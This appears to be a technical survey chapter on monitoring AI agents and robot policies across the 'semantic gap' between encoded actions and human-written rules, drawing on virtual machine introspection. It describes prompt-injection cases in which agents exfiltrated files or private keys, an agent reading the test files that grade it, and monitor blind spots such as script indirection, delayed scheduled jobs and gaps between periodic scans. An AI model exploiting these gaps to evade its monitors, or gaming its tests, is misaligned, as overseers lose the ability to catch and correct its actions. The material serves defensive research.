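# The semantic gap between encoded actions and the monitors that judge them

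## Encoded actions, monitors and the semantic gap

Many robots and software agents now run on learned policies, which acquire their behaviour from training data and choose each action based on what they observe. People tend to write the limits on such a policy in ordinary words. A rule for a robot that clears a dinner table might be "do not put the gripper in the guest's water". The monitor that enforces this rule may receive a list of numbers like this several times a second: 0.012, −0.004, −0.031, 0.00, 0.05, 0.00, 1. Three of the numbers move the hand, three turn it, and the last opens or closes the fingers. None of them represents a glass, water or a guest. The semantic gap is this difference between the terms people use to write a rule and the signals available for checking it.

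The *policy* is the learned system that chose the seven numbers. The *action encoding* is the form in which the policy outputs an action. Here the form is numbers, but in other systems it may be a token, a latent vector (a learned code with no fixed human meaning), a pair of screen coordinates or a command string. The *executor* carries out the action, and may be a motor controller, a web browser or a shell (the program that runs typed commands). The *monitor* judges the policy's actions from outside the policy. In *reconstruction*, the monitor infers from low-level signals what an action is or does.

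In the dinner table example, reconstruction starts with the monitor adding the three displacements to the hand's present position to calculate where the hand will be. The monitor must get the present position from the robot's joint sensors because the action does not contain it. It needs another source, usually a camera and a model that interprets the picture, to determine where the glass stands, whether it holds water and whose it is.

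*LabGuard* (2026), which concerns laboratory robots, summarizes the whole process as G(r) = z and E(compile(z), s, a) = v. A model G turns a written rule r into a machine-checkable specification z. A checker E takes the compiled specification, the current state of the laboratory s and the controller's proposed action a, and returns a verdict v, which is pass, modify or block. This works only if the state and the action are already expressed in the terms that the specification uses, and getting them into those terms is the hard part.

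### Three settings

The robot case is the most physical. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction and puts out actions. Often it puts out an action chunk, a short run of future actions at once, so that ten steps of seven numbers reach the monitor as a list of seventy. ("Decoding action tokens and latent actions" explains how a model produces such numbers.)

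Even a perfect reading of the seventy numbers may not show whether an action is safe. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs simulated household scenes that share a layout, a skill and comparable motor demands, and differ only in what makes the action dangerous. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in one scene and on a cooktop in the other. Fine-tuning four VLAs on safe demonstrations alone improved their performance on the safe tasks but also led them to complete more of the hazardous ones. A physical Franka arm showed the same pattern. A monitor with access only to the motor commands would have almost no basis for distinguishing the paired scenes. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) gives another household example, in which a cup of water calls for a different motion from an empty cup when electronics are nearby.

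Robotics has long had good tools for a narrower kind of rule. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes physical safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of an unsafe set of physical states, a problem control theory has addressed for decades. "Do not leave a blanket on a space heater" is harder, because a robot cannot tell from geometry alone that heaters are meant to produce heat. The paper also places physical and semantic safety on a spectrum. The water rule sits somewhere in the middle, because it depends on the gripper's position, which is geometric, and also on what the glass contains and who owns it.

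A log of a click's coordinates does not record where the click landed unless it also records the convention for reading them. Suppose a computer-use agent, a policy that operates a desktop by mouse and keyboard, outputs a click at (500, 500). Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested agents under several conventions for such actions in *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*. One uses whole numbers from 0 to 999 on each axis, whatever the screen size. Another uses pixels, and a third accepts short programs for PyAutoGUI, a Python library that moves the mouse and presses keys. On a 1920 by 1080 desktop, (500, 500) is almost the centre of the screen in the 0–999 convention but well left of centre in pixels. If the policy worked from a screenshot shrunk to 1280 by 720, the executor multiplies the pixel coordinates by 1.5 and clicks at (750, 750).

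Agents themselves make encoding errors. *Tactile* (2026) lists mixing screenshot pixels, scaled pixels and global screen coordinates as a common failure. When Zhao and colleagues changed only the action interface on a fixed set of 55 desktop tasks, the mean score of the model Qwen3.8 Flash Next fell from 81.64 to 28.90 out of 100, while Kimi K3's rose from 32.72 to 87.66. In one failed episode, the model supplied each coordinate as a one-item list where the interface required a plain integer. The executor rejected all three attempts, and the episode ended before anything happened on the screen.

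Even when a monitor has the right pixel, it still has to work out what the click is for. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) separates the semantic action, such as "type this review into the Description field", from the commands that carry it out, such as clicking at (x, y) and then typing the text. One function generates the action from the instruction, the history and the screen, and another grounds it in commands. The separation is conceptual, since a single model may do both in one call. In that case there may be no separate statement of the semantic action, and the monitor has to infer it from the commands.

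Inferring a click's effect from its position alone produces measurable errors. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) define the outcome of a click as a function o(s, p) of the interface state s and the point p. They executed the clicks of three strong models on two live web applications and compared the results with the usual test, which counts a click as correct only if it lands inside one marked box. About one in five of the rejected clicks on a code-hosting site, and one in three on a shop, did what the instruction asked. Typically the click had landed on a second link to the same page or on the label of a checkbox. The rate depends heavily on the interface. In a separate audit of screenshots from a public benchmark, reviewers judged 14.4% of the rejected clicks on web pages equivalent to a correct click, compared with about 1% on mobile and desktop screens. These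 figures concern benchmark grading, but a monitor that maps coordinates to boxes would make the same errors.

A coding agent's commands make system calls, which are requests to the core of the operating system (the kernel) to open a file, start a program or make a connection. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose task is to "find and fix the bug in the authentication module". The system calls for this task are a series of openat2 calls, which open files, and execve calls, which start a compiler and then the tests. An agent turned against its user makes the same kinds of calls. In one trial, hidden instructions on a web page led an agent to send a system file to an outside server during an ordinary build. The AgentSight software merged the 521 events in the trace into 37 by linking system activity to the model's messages, and a second language model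 then judged the merged events inconsistent with the task.

Zheng and colleagues use "semantic gap" for the distance between an agent's intent and its system calls. The sense used here is a little broader, since a rule may concern effects that nobody intended. But intent often determines how an action should be judged. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, note that a write to the file that schedules recurring jobs is benign or malicious only relative to the request behind it. Inspecting the write more closely therefore would not show which it is.

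### Watching an operating system from outside

Computer security ran into this problem a quarter of a century ago, with operating systems in the place of policies. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, close enough to the real thing that an ordinary operating system runs inside it. That operating system is the *guest*. The layer beneath, which shares out the real processor and memory among the guests, is the *hypervisor*. (Older papers call it a virtual machine monitor, which is unfortunate, because it is not a monitor in the sense defined above.)

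In 2001 Peter Chen and Brian Noble of the University of Michigan proposed moving operating systems into virtual machines so that security services could run underneath them. They named two main difficulties, speed and the semantic gap. A service below the guest operating system receives disk blocks, for instance, and cannot check the integrity of a file system unless it knows how the guest arranges files on the disk. Some services avoid this difficulty, such as one that logs enough to replay everything the machine did without using any information about files, but anyone who wants to interpret the log faces the same difficulty.

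Two years later, Garfinkel and Rosenblum introduced the term *virtual machine introspection* (VMI) for inspecting a guest from outside, in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*. An intrusion detector that runs on the machine it protects has an excellent view of that machine, but an intruder who takes over the machine can switch the detector off or make it issue false reports. A detector on the network is much harder to attack but has a poor view of what happens inside the machine. Garfinkel and Rosenblum kept most of both advantages by placing the detector outside the guest but on the same hardware. The hypervisor isolates the detector from the guest, lets it inspect all of the guest's memory and registers, and can interrupt certain operations as they happen.

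The arrangement is worthwhile only if the hypervisor is harder to break than the guest. *SoK*, a 2014 survey of introspection research by Jain, Baig and colleagues, offers some evidence that it is. The Xen hypervisor had about half a million lines of code, compared with 12 million for the Linux kernel. Between 2006 and early 2014, Xen had 24 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and the Linux kernel had 903. Vulnerability counts also depend on how hard people look, but the difference is large.

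A monitor outside the guest can't directly see the files, processes and users that security rules concern, because the hypervisor works with memory pages, registers and interrupts. Garfinkel and Rosenblum therefore put a translation layer into their prototype, Livewire. The layer interprets raw memory using debugging information from the guest's kernel to determine, for example, which processes are running. Much of the layer was an existing Linux program for examining the memory of crashed machines.

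### Listing the running processes

The process list is the standard example in this literature, and it has a practical use. Malicious software often hides by tampering with the guest's own listing command. One of Livewire's modules compared the list from outside with the list that the guest printed, and treated any conflict as a sign of tampering. To get the outside list, a monitor goes through roughly these steps, which follow the account by Jain and colleagues:

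1. **Fetch the memory.** The hypervisor supplies the guest's memory pages and the processor's registers. One register holds the address of the page tables, which translate the addresses the guest uses into physical locations. Without that register the monitor cannot reliably piece the guest's memory together. This step assumes that the hypervisor is sound.
2. **Get the layout of a process record.** Linux describes each process in a structure named task_struct, which in version 3.10 has more than fifty fields. The monitor's developer takes the definition from the source code. The assumption is that the running kernel has the same layout, and a new release or a different compiler can change it. Linux releases come every two or three months.
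3. **Find the first record.** A published symbol, init_task, marks the start of the list. The monitor assumes that the guest still uses the symbol in that way.
4. **Interpret the bytes.** The monitor lays the definition over the memory at that address and reads off the command line, the user and the scheduling priority. It assumes that the contents are true. Jain, Baig and colleagues, in *Introspections on the Semantic Gap*, a shorter article from 2015, point out how hard it is to verify that the program name in a record describes what is really running.
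5. **Follow the pointers.** Each record holds the address of the next, and the monitor continues until it has gone through the list. It assumes that every process is on the list. Linux keeps a separate structure for deciding what runs next, so a process can be missing from the list and run all the same.

The monitor also assumes that data structures don't change while it reads them. If the guest keeps running during the read, the monitor may catch a structure halfway through an update and report a fault where there is none. Pausing the guest avoids this but slows the guest down.

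A monitor may need to reconstruct more than processes. According to work that Jain and colleagues cite, a typical running Linux kernel contained 29,488 instances of 231 types of core structures for scheduling, memory, and input and output.

### The weak gap and the strong gap

The assumptions in the list can fail by accident, as when a new kernel release moves a field and the monitor prints nonsense until a developer updates the definition. They can also fail because someone who controls the guest deliberately causes the monitor to misread it. Jain and colleagues found that the literature used "semantic gap" for both problems, often without saying which, and proposed separate names. The *weak semantic gap* is the engineering problem of building introspection tools for a guest that behaves as expected. The *strong semantic gap* is the security problem of reconstructing meaning when the guest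 is untrusted and may mislead the monitor. A solution to the strong problem could not assume that the guest was benign while the tool was learning its structures, and would have to check any inferences from the guest's source code at run time before relying on them.

They judged the weak problem largely solved and the strong one open, for reasons explained in "When the monitored system can change what its signals mean". Both definitions apply to learned policies with little change. The weak gap covers a policy that outputs actions in an awkward encoding but does nothing to obscure them. The strong gap covers a policy that may mislead the monitor because of its training or an outsider's influence. The discussion below covers the weak gap first, from the choice of where to observe to agreement between monitor and executor, and then the strong gap.

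### Where the analogy stops

The conclusion that the weak gap is solved does not carry over to trained networks, because introspection tools bridged that gap with the help of documentation. Jain and colleagues describe three ways to learn the layout of a guest's data structures: an expert writes the descriptions by hand, a program extracts them from source code, or a program watches a trusted copy of the system run and infers the regularities. The expert needs knowledge of the system's internal workings, and source analysis needs the source. Neither is available in that sense for a trained network. Its developers have the code that runs it and the trained parameters, but no file stating that the fortieth entry of some internal vector holds the distance to the glass. Zheng and colleagues make a related point about agents. An analyst can read the intent of conventional software in its source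 code in advance, whereas an agent is given its intent in natural language and turns it into actions only at run time.

Learning from a trusted copy is the one approach that has a counterpart here. Jain and colleagues compare it to supervised machine learning, and it works much like a *probe*, a small model trained to read one property from another model's internal vectors. A probe is weaker, though, because there is no source text to check it against, whereas an introspection developer can check a learned description against the kernel's source. Sinha and colleagues consider research that tries to explain what goes on inside robot models to be still at an early stage.

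Documentation is better at the edges of the system. Someone chose and documented the 0–999 convention, and shells, browsers and motor controllers are ordinary software with manuals. A monitor that works on the policy's final output is therefore in a fairly similar position to an introspection tool, unlike one that works on the policy's internal vectors.

The analogy also fails because the robot's computer may not contain the answer. The hypervisor can read all of the guest's memory, which determines whether a process exists. But the policy may never have represented whether the glass in the dining room holds water, and the monitor's camera may not show it, so a complete record of the robot's computation could still leave the question unanswered. Sinha and colleagues consider it extremely challenging even to define a state description that captures both the physical and semantic sides of a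 scene, and infeasible to list in advance all the rules that might apply to it.

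## Choosing the point at which to observe

A policy's action passes through several stages before it changes anything, and a monitor can read it at any of them. The choice of stage determines how much the monitor has to reconstruct and whether it can still stop the action. The table shows an action by the dinner-table robot and one by a coding agent at each of five stages.

| Observation point | Table-clearing robot | Coding agent |
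|---|---|---|
| Internal vectors | The network's activity while it computes the next action chunk | The network's activity just before it calls a tool |
| Encoded action | Seventy numbers | The tokens of a command |
| Decoded command | Ten target positions for the hand | "Run this script", with its arguments |
| System call or motor signal | The torque for each joint | Requests to open a file or make a connection |
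| Effect on the world | The gripper is in the water | A file has changed, or data has reached another computer |

### What a monitor can see at each point

Monitoring a policy's internal vectors gives the earliest warning, because the policy has not yet produced any output. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal vectors just before a tool call and breaks them into simpler features. One probe estimates whether the task needs a tool, and another estimates how risky the call would be. The monitor uses these estimates to allow the call, send it for review or block it. (The section "Measuring how often the monitor is right" discusses probes on robot policies.) But a probe detects only the property its developer trained it to detect, and the model's state before a call does not determine what the tool will do once it runs.

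The encoded action records exactly what the policy output, and the monitor can still block it before it reaches the executor. When the policy outputs an action chunk, the monitor can check all ten steps before the robot takes the first. But the encoded action contains no information from outside the policy, such as the convention for interpreting the numbers or the position of the glass.

Decoding supplies the convention needed to interpret an encoded action. For a software agent, the result is often a tool call with a name and labelled arguments, which is much easier to compare with a written rule. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a cycle for checking such calls. The monitor holds the call t and calculates the state it would produce from the current state s, written s′ = Δ(s, t). If the rules forbid s′, the monitor blocks the call, keeps s as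 its record of the state and returns the reason to the agent. The weak point is Δ, the function that predicts what a call does, because it is easy to write for "send this email to this address" but very hard to write for "run this script".

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that is checking a bibliography when a malicious instruction leads it to run a helper script. The agent's own log contains a single tool call, which finished successfully. The system calls include a request to open the user's private key, followed by a connection to an unfamiliar server.

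In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of indirection defeats a monitor. They took 38 rules from real coding projects and had a model write five traces of agent activity for each. Three of the five broke the rule: one through a direct tool call, one through a script, and one through an auxiliary file that looked harmless. Three existing methods that check tool calls detected 34% to 40% of the violations, while ActPlane, which checks operations in the kernel, detected 77.2%. The tool-call methods got almost all of the traces with a harmless-looking file wrong. Many of ActPlane's misses came from rules that a model had translated too narrowly, and one round of revision fixed 26 of the 28 cases it had got wrong.

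A monitor at the system-call level can still act in time, because Linux has hooks where a small program can deny an operation before it proceeds (*ContractWarden*, 2026). ActPlane can deny operations this way or, more crudely, kill the offending process after the operation has happened. The equivalent point for a robot is the motor signal, which a monitor can hold or cut regardless of the intended action, although an arm that is already moving takes time to stop.

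System calls don't always reveal harm that comes later. Bühler and colleagues ran an agent on tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the supporting files. The agent carried out the malicious behaviour in 18 runs. Fixed rules applied to system calls caught 14 of these and raised no alerts in the 32 runs where the agent did not carry it out. In all four missed runs, a script changed the project's settings so that a later upload could go to the wrong place, and the change itself stayed inside the folder where the agent was allowed to write.

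Most rules concern an action's effect on the world, so a monitor that observes the effect needs the least inference about what the action did. But by then the action has usually happened. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem for software by running each command in a disposable layer over the file system, recording its system calls and holding its outgoing network requests at a local proxy. It translates the record into simple actions such as "copy" and "upload" and checks these against the rules. If they pass, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both. A robot can't do this outside a simulation, because physical effects such as spilled water can't be discarded.

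### Where introspection tools run

Designers of virtual machine introspection faced a similar choice. Jain and colleagues list four places for the monitor: a sibling virtual machine, the hypervisor, the guest itself and hardware.

A monitor in a sibling virtual machine runs on its own trusted operating system and reads the guest's memory. An intruder in the guest cannot tamper with the monitor directly. Some designs can run ordinary tools, such as the standard Linux process lister, with their reads redirected to the guest. This can be very slow, with reported overheads of 9.3 to 500 times in one such system.

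A monitor in the hypervisor can control the guest as well as read it. For example, it can mark a page of memory as read-only, so that any attempt to write there passes control to the hypervisor.

Code inside the guest has the easiest access to files and processes, because it can call the guest's own functions. The hypervisor can protect this code from tampering, but the code still depends on the guest to schedule it and return accurate results.

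Some hardware monitors are add-on cards that copy the machine's memory and send it to a second computer. The card is separate from all the software on the machine, but its copy doesn't include the page-table register, which the monitor needs to interpret the memory.

The best place to observe also depends on which layers the owner trusts. Cloud customers now use confidential virtual machines for sensitive work. In these machines, the processor keeps the hypervisor out of the guest's memory, which protects the customer from a dishonest cloud provider but rules out introspection from the hypervisor. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) moved the monitor into the small trusted layer that manages confidential machines on Arm processors. An earlier system for AMD processors put the monitor in a privileged tier inside the guest. On a simulated Arm platform, RealmEye detected a real rootkit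 (malicious software that hides in the kernel) as it concealed processes and redirected system calls.

### Synchronous and periodic checks

A synchronous monitor pauses the guest while it examines an operation. An asynchronous monitor examines memory while the guest runs, usually at intervals. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) divides introspection tools similarly, into those that fetch the guest's state at fixed intervals and those that respond to an event inside the guest.

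Every system in Jain and colleagues' survey that prevents violations is synchronous, because a periodic scan finds an operation only after it has happened. To prevent violations by scanning, the monitor would have to stop the guest at every write to memory, which would be far too slow. These systems therefore guard a few places that rarely change, such as the kernel's code and certain pointers to it.

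Periodic scans are popular because they add little overhead. The survey by Jain and colleagues cites a system that took 50 milliseconds to scan a guest. One scan every 5 seconds takes up 0.05/5 of the time, or 1%, and the guest runs unobserved for the other 4.95 seconds. If an intruder makes a lasting change, the next scan finds it after about 2.5 seconds on average. But a process that starts at a random moment and exits after half a second has only a (0.5 + 0.05)/5, or 11%, chance of overlapping with any part of a scan. Scanning once a second would raise the chance to 55% and the overhead to 5%. Some scans are also much slower, and the survey gives a range from tens of milliseconds to several minutes. A tool that needs one minute per scan could stay within 1% overhead only by scanning no more than once every 100 minutes.

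A robot that carries out ten actions a second would complete about fifty between scans 5 seconds apart, enough to put its gripper in the guest's water and take it out again. To prevent this, a monitor would have to check each action or chunk before the robot carries it out.

Synchronous checks slow software agents relatively little, because the model spends seconds composing each step and the checks take microseconds. With 32 rules active, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session. The overhead reached 8.4% with 100 rules during compilation of the Linux kernel, which involves far more file and process activity per second. This agrees with Jain and colleagues' observation that synchronous checks work well only when the events of interest are fairly rare.

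A monitor that sees an action before it happens may still be unable to stop it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) gives the example of an adapter that reports a tool request before the tool runs but has permission only to observe, so the monitor's verdict can't block the request, however early it arrives. Developers also have to decide whether, when a monitor crashes or misses its deadline, the system should let the action proceed without a verdict (fail-open) or prevent it where it can (fail-closed).

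### Rules about several operations

More frequent scans don't help with a rule about a sequence of operations. Jain and colleagues give the example of a rule that every outgoing network packet must come from an open socket (the kernel's record of a connection). The queue of outgoing packets doesn't record where each packet came from, so a snapshot of memory cannot show whether a packet broke the rule. To check that, the monitor would have to follow each packet into the queue.

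Coding projects have many rules like this. In the ActPlane work, Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 rules that 64 popular projects had written for coding agents. About 16% of the rules depended on several events, and 81% of the projects had at least one such rule. "Run the full test suite before committing" is typical. After the commit, the project's files may look the same whether or not the tests ran, so the monitor needs to record when the tests last passed and whether anyone has edited the code since.

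Tether keeps this kind of memory as labels on files. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent may upload a status report but must not upload a confidential inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into it, and uploads the report again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload. It marks the report as sensitive when the agent copies the inventory, so it refuses the second upload. A monitor that judged each command separately would have to treat both uploads alike.

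### AgentSight and AgentLoupe

Labels of this kind record where data came from. Two other systems try to record why an agent acted by linking low-level events to the messages that prompted them. Both systems observe agents without blocking them.

AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, collects two streams of data. One contains the messages between the agent and its language model, which AgentSight reads inside the encryption library before encryption or after decryption. The other contains kernel events such as starting a program or opening a file. AgentSight uses three clues to join them:

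- **Ancestry.** It follows every process that the agent starts, and every process that those start in turn.
- **Time.** It looks for events within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a message from the model.
- **Arguments.** It looks for file names, web addresses and commands that appear both in the message and in the system call.

A second language model judges the joined record asynchronously, so the harm may be done before its verdict arrives.

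Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown on three programming tasks, with three runs per condition. It was 3.4% for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, averaging 2.9%. Their evidence that AgentSight detects problems is three case studies. One is the build with hidden instructions described earlier, with its 521 events reduced to 37. In another, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments. In the third, six coding agents delayed each other by competing for locked files. These cases show that the method can work, but they don't provide a detection rate or false-alarm rate.

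Bao and colleagues object that AgentSight loses track of delayed effects. Suppose a compromised agent writes a script and schedules it to run every hour. An hour later, the system's scheduler starts the script. AgentSight would have no way to connect the script's network activity with the conversation that caused it, because the scheduler is not a descendant of the agent and an hour is far outside the half-second window. Bao and colleagues also point out that matching text can suggest, but not prove, that two events concern the same file.

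AgentLoupe (October 2026) gives each new prompt a numbered label and attaches it to the processes and files the agent uses. A new process inherits its parent's label. When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any process that later opens the file. Labels also pass between processes through sockets. In the scheduling example, the label stayed on the script until the scheduler ran it, and AgentLoupe traced the resulting connection back to the original exchange. In a second case, AgentLoupe linked a session that planted an instruction in a project file to a later session that obeyed it.

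This tracking adds overhead. AgentLoupe slowed three similar tasks by 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%, while AgentSight slowed them by 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on the same machine. With label tracking switched off, AgentLoupe's overhead was about the same as AgentSight's.

The criticism of AgentSight is persuasive, but it rests on AgentSight's design, not on a side-by-side test on delayed attacks, which Bao and colleagues leave for future work. They also acknowledge not measuring how often their labels spread too far or fail to spread. If a process opens one labelled file and then writes twenty others, all twenty get the label, whether or not any information passed to them from the first. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label with each independent prompt.

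Over-labelling can cause false alarms. Tether raised 74 on 1,590 harmless agent runs, and 17 of those alarms came from commands such as a text search through every folder. Such a search opens secret files along with all the others, so Tether has to treat the agent as having read them.

### The dispute over level

Zheng and colleagues argue in the AgentSight paper for observing agents at a low level, because agent software changes constantly, whereas system calls and network protocols change slowly and an agent cannot act without them. *ClawLess* (2026) also relies on the stability of system calls, but describes a significant gap between them and the high-level rules it has to enforce.

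*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for securing agents, favours observation closer to intent. It compares four placements: a gateway between the agent and its tools, code inside the agent's software, a kernel monitor, and a hook provided by the vendor of a hosted agent. It rates the kernel monitor as the hardest to bypass but the worst at revealing what an action means. A kernel monitor observes calls such as "connect" and "write", but not the user's request or the fact that the agent is sending an email. The specification therefore accepts kernel monitoring only as a backstop to a monitor with more context. Code inside the agent has the fullest context but is easier to bypass. These ratings are untested judgements. The specification also describes the tool interface as stable, so stability alone does not determine where to observe.

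*A²E* (2026) takes the higher-level approach and records an agent's work as model calls, tool uses and skills. An auditor can read such a record without reconstructing anything, but Bühler and colleagues' stolen-key example shows how much can happen inside one recorded tool use.

Others want to move in the opposite direction, towards outcomes. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) argues that a person can approve dozens of operations, each reasonable, and end up with a result that nobody authorized. Its main example is a coding agent that deleted 1,206 executive records after eight days of acceptable work. This is an opinion essay, but the problem it describes also defeats a snapshot, because the violation is in the sequence. Outcomes can also mislead. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which every run had passed its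 tests. In 16 of them the agent had done something unrelated to the task, and in six of those it had read the test files used to grade it.

Sistla and colleagues made the most direct comparison of levels of observation by testing Tether against the automatic monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That monitor uses a language model to read each proposed command. Tether stopped all 344 attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. Claude Code's monitor stopped 91.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. Given Tether's rules, it stopped 89.2% and its false-alarm rate fell to 3.5%. The monitor could not detect attacks hidden inside scripts.

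These figures make Tether look somewhat better than it is. The comparison includes only runs whose actions Tether can trace and model, and the researchers had refined its rules on traces from the same benchmarks. They also found that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other could be judged only by inspecting content. If an agent adds malicious code to a file it is allowed to edit, it makes the same system calls as it would for a legitimate edit.

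The right level at which to observe depends partly on the rule. In the ActPlane collection, 29% of the rules could be checked against a single system event, such as a push to the main branch. Another 38% required the monitor to read a file's contents, and 17% concerned things like explaining one's reasoning, which leave no trace in the operating system. A project with all these kinds of rules needs more than one observation point.

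None of these comparisons includes a robot, where low-level monitoring is probably weaker. A system call to open a file usually includes the file's name, but a motor signal doesn't identify the glass. A monitor that observes motor signals therefore gains coverage but still depends on the camera.

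## Decoding action tokens and latent actions

Many VLAs were developed from language models, which output sequences of tokens. Each token is a whole number that stands for an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and the entries are mostly pieces of words. To control a robot with such a model, developers assign some of the entries to actions. For example, *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) overwrites the least-used entries with action tokens. A decoder then turns the tokens the policy chooses into motor commands.

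A monitor that reads action tokens needs the same decoder the robot uses, and it can usually have a copy, because the robot needs the decoder to move. Latent actions are harder to decode because a model learns these codes from video, and nobody supplies a decoder that turns them into commands.

### One token for each number

The robot policies RT-2 and OpenVLA use *binning*. For each dimension of the action, the developers divide the range of values in the training data into equal bins, usually 256. The token for a value is the number of the bin it falls in.

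If the hand can move up to 20 mm forward or back, the range is 40 mm and each of the 256 bins is 40/256 = 0.15625 mm wide. The first number in the dinner-table example was 0.012, a movement of 12 mm. That is 32 mm above the bottom of the range, and 32/0.15625 = 204.8, so it falls in bin 204, counting from zero. A decoder that returns the middle of the bin gives −20 + 204.5 × 0.15625 = 11.95 mm. The rounding error can't exceed half a bin, or about 0.08 mm, which is negligible for a rule about a glass of water.

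The token's place in the sequence determines the rest. With seven numbers per step, the 1st, 8th and 15th tokens are the forward movement at steps one, two and three. A monitor can therefore decode any single token if it knows the token's place, the range and the number of bins. Published descriptions do not always agree on these. Pertsch and colleagues give 256 as the usual number of bins, while *TokenPB* (2026) describes the RT-2 and OpenVLA scheme with 512. With 512 bins over the same range, bin 204 would decode to −4 mm, and the hand would move the other way. (The wrong range does similar damage, as "Making the monitor and the executor read an action the same way" explains.)

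Binning has a small safety benefit, because no token in this example can move the hand more than 2 cm in one step. But fifty of these steps in the same direction could move it a metre.

The drawback of binning is that it produces long sequences. A robot arm that takes 50 actions a second, each with seven dimensions, needs 350 tokens for one second of movement, and a two-armed robot needs 700. Neighbouring tokens are also nearly identical, so a model can score well in training by copying the last one. Pertsch and colleagues showed this by training a small model to draw a smooth curve through four points. As they raised the number of samples per curve from 25 to 800, the model's error grew steeply, until it just repeated the first value. On real robots, policies with binned tokens made no progress at clearing a table (20 actions a second) or folding shirts (50 actions a second).

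### FAST

Pertsch and colleagues designed FAST to remove this repetition. It compresses a whole action chunk, in much the same way as the JPEG format compresses a picture:

1. Scale each dimension so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data become −1 and 1.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform to each dimension. This rewrites the values over time as a sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast, with one coefficient for the size of each wave.
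3. Multiply the coefficients by 10 and round them to whole numbers. Most of them become zero.
4. Put the whole numbers into one list, with the slowest wave of every dimension first, then the next slowest of every dimension, and so on.
5. Replace frequent runs of numbers with single tokens. This is byte-pair encoding, which language models use to compress text. The default vocabulary has 1,024 tokens.

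The decoder reverses the steps. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) gives coefficient k for H steps as the sum over t of A(t) · cos(π(t + ½)k/H). If one dimension has the scaled values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 over four time steps, the coefficients are 2.00, −0.63, 0.00 and −0.04, which step 3 turns into 20, −6, 0 and 0. Decoding these gives 0.22, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.78, close to the original values.

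Unlike a binned token, which belongs to a particular moment, each coefficient affects the whole movement. If the −6 became 6, all four steps would change, and the decoded values would be 0.78, 0.61, 0.39 and 0.22.

After the merging in step 5, a token is no longer tied even to a particular dimension. Suppose the action has a second dimension that stays at zero, so the list is 20, 0, −6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. If the vocabulary has tokens for "20, 0", "−6, 0" and "0, 0, 0, 0", three tokens cover all eight numbers. The middle token always expands to −6 and 0, but the positions of those numbers in the list depend on the tokens before it. After a two-number token, the −6 affects the first dimension. After a three-number token, it would be one place later and affect the second, so a sideways movement might become a vertical one. A monitor therefore can't interpret a single FAST token on its own and has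 to decode the whole chunk.

Decoding a whole chunk is quick and needs only the token dictionary and the scaling values. The encoding also uses fewer tokens. In the comparison by Pertsch and colleagues, one second of single-arm movement at 15 actions a second took 29 tokens instead of 105, and one second of two-armed shirt folding took 53 instead of 700.

The rounding in FAST loses some detail when the encoder turns recorded demonstrations into training tokens. This doesn't make the monitor's reading less exact, because at run time the monitor and the executor decode the same tokens and get the same numbers.

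Chan and Kao provide some evidence about how much the early tokens contain. They tested π0-FAST, a version of the robot policy π0 that outputs FAST tokens. Four blocks were placed around a bowl, and the instruction didn't specify which block to pick up. Before the policy produced a chunk, they fixed its first few tokens to encode a movement towards a particular block. With one fixed token, the robot took the intended block in 38% of trials, not far above the 25% expected by chance. With two, it did so every time. Fixing two later tokens had less effect, although the robot still picked up a block.

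In this task, the first two of a chunk's 8 to 36 tokens were therefore enough to set the broad direction, and the policy filled in the rest itself. A monitor would still need to read the later tokens, because they carry the finer corrections, which may decide whether a gripper passes beside a glass or hits it.

A FAST sequence can also fail to decode properly. A chunk of ten steps and seven dimensions needs exactly 70 whole numbers, but the policy could choose tokens that expand to 68. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) makes "total decodability" a requirement for a good tokenizer (the encoder and decoder together), meaning that any sequence the policy outputs must decode to an executable action. Without this property, the executor's developer has to decide how to handle a malformed sequence, and the monitor has to apply the same rule.

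### Continuous outputs

Some VLAs have a separate network that outputs actions directly as numbers instead of tokens, usually by diffusion or flow matching. Both methods start with a chunk of random numbers and change it in small steps (ten in the original π0) until it resembles an action from the training data. In diffusion, the network learns to remove noise that the developers added to recorded actions, while in flow matching it learns which way to move from the noise towards a recorded action.

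The monitor therefore has little to decode. It waits for the last step, because earlier versions of the chunk are still partly noise, then converts the scaled numbers into physical units. It can't reliably determine the action by running its own copy of the policy on the same camera image, since a different random start may lead to a different movement.

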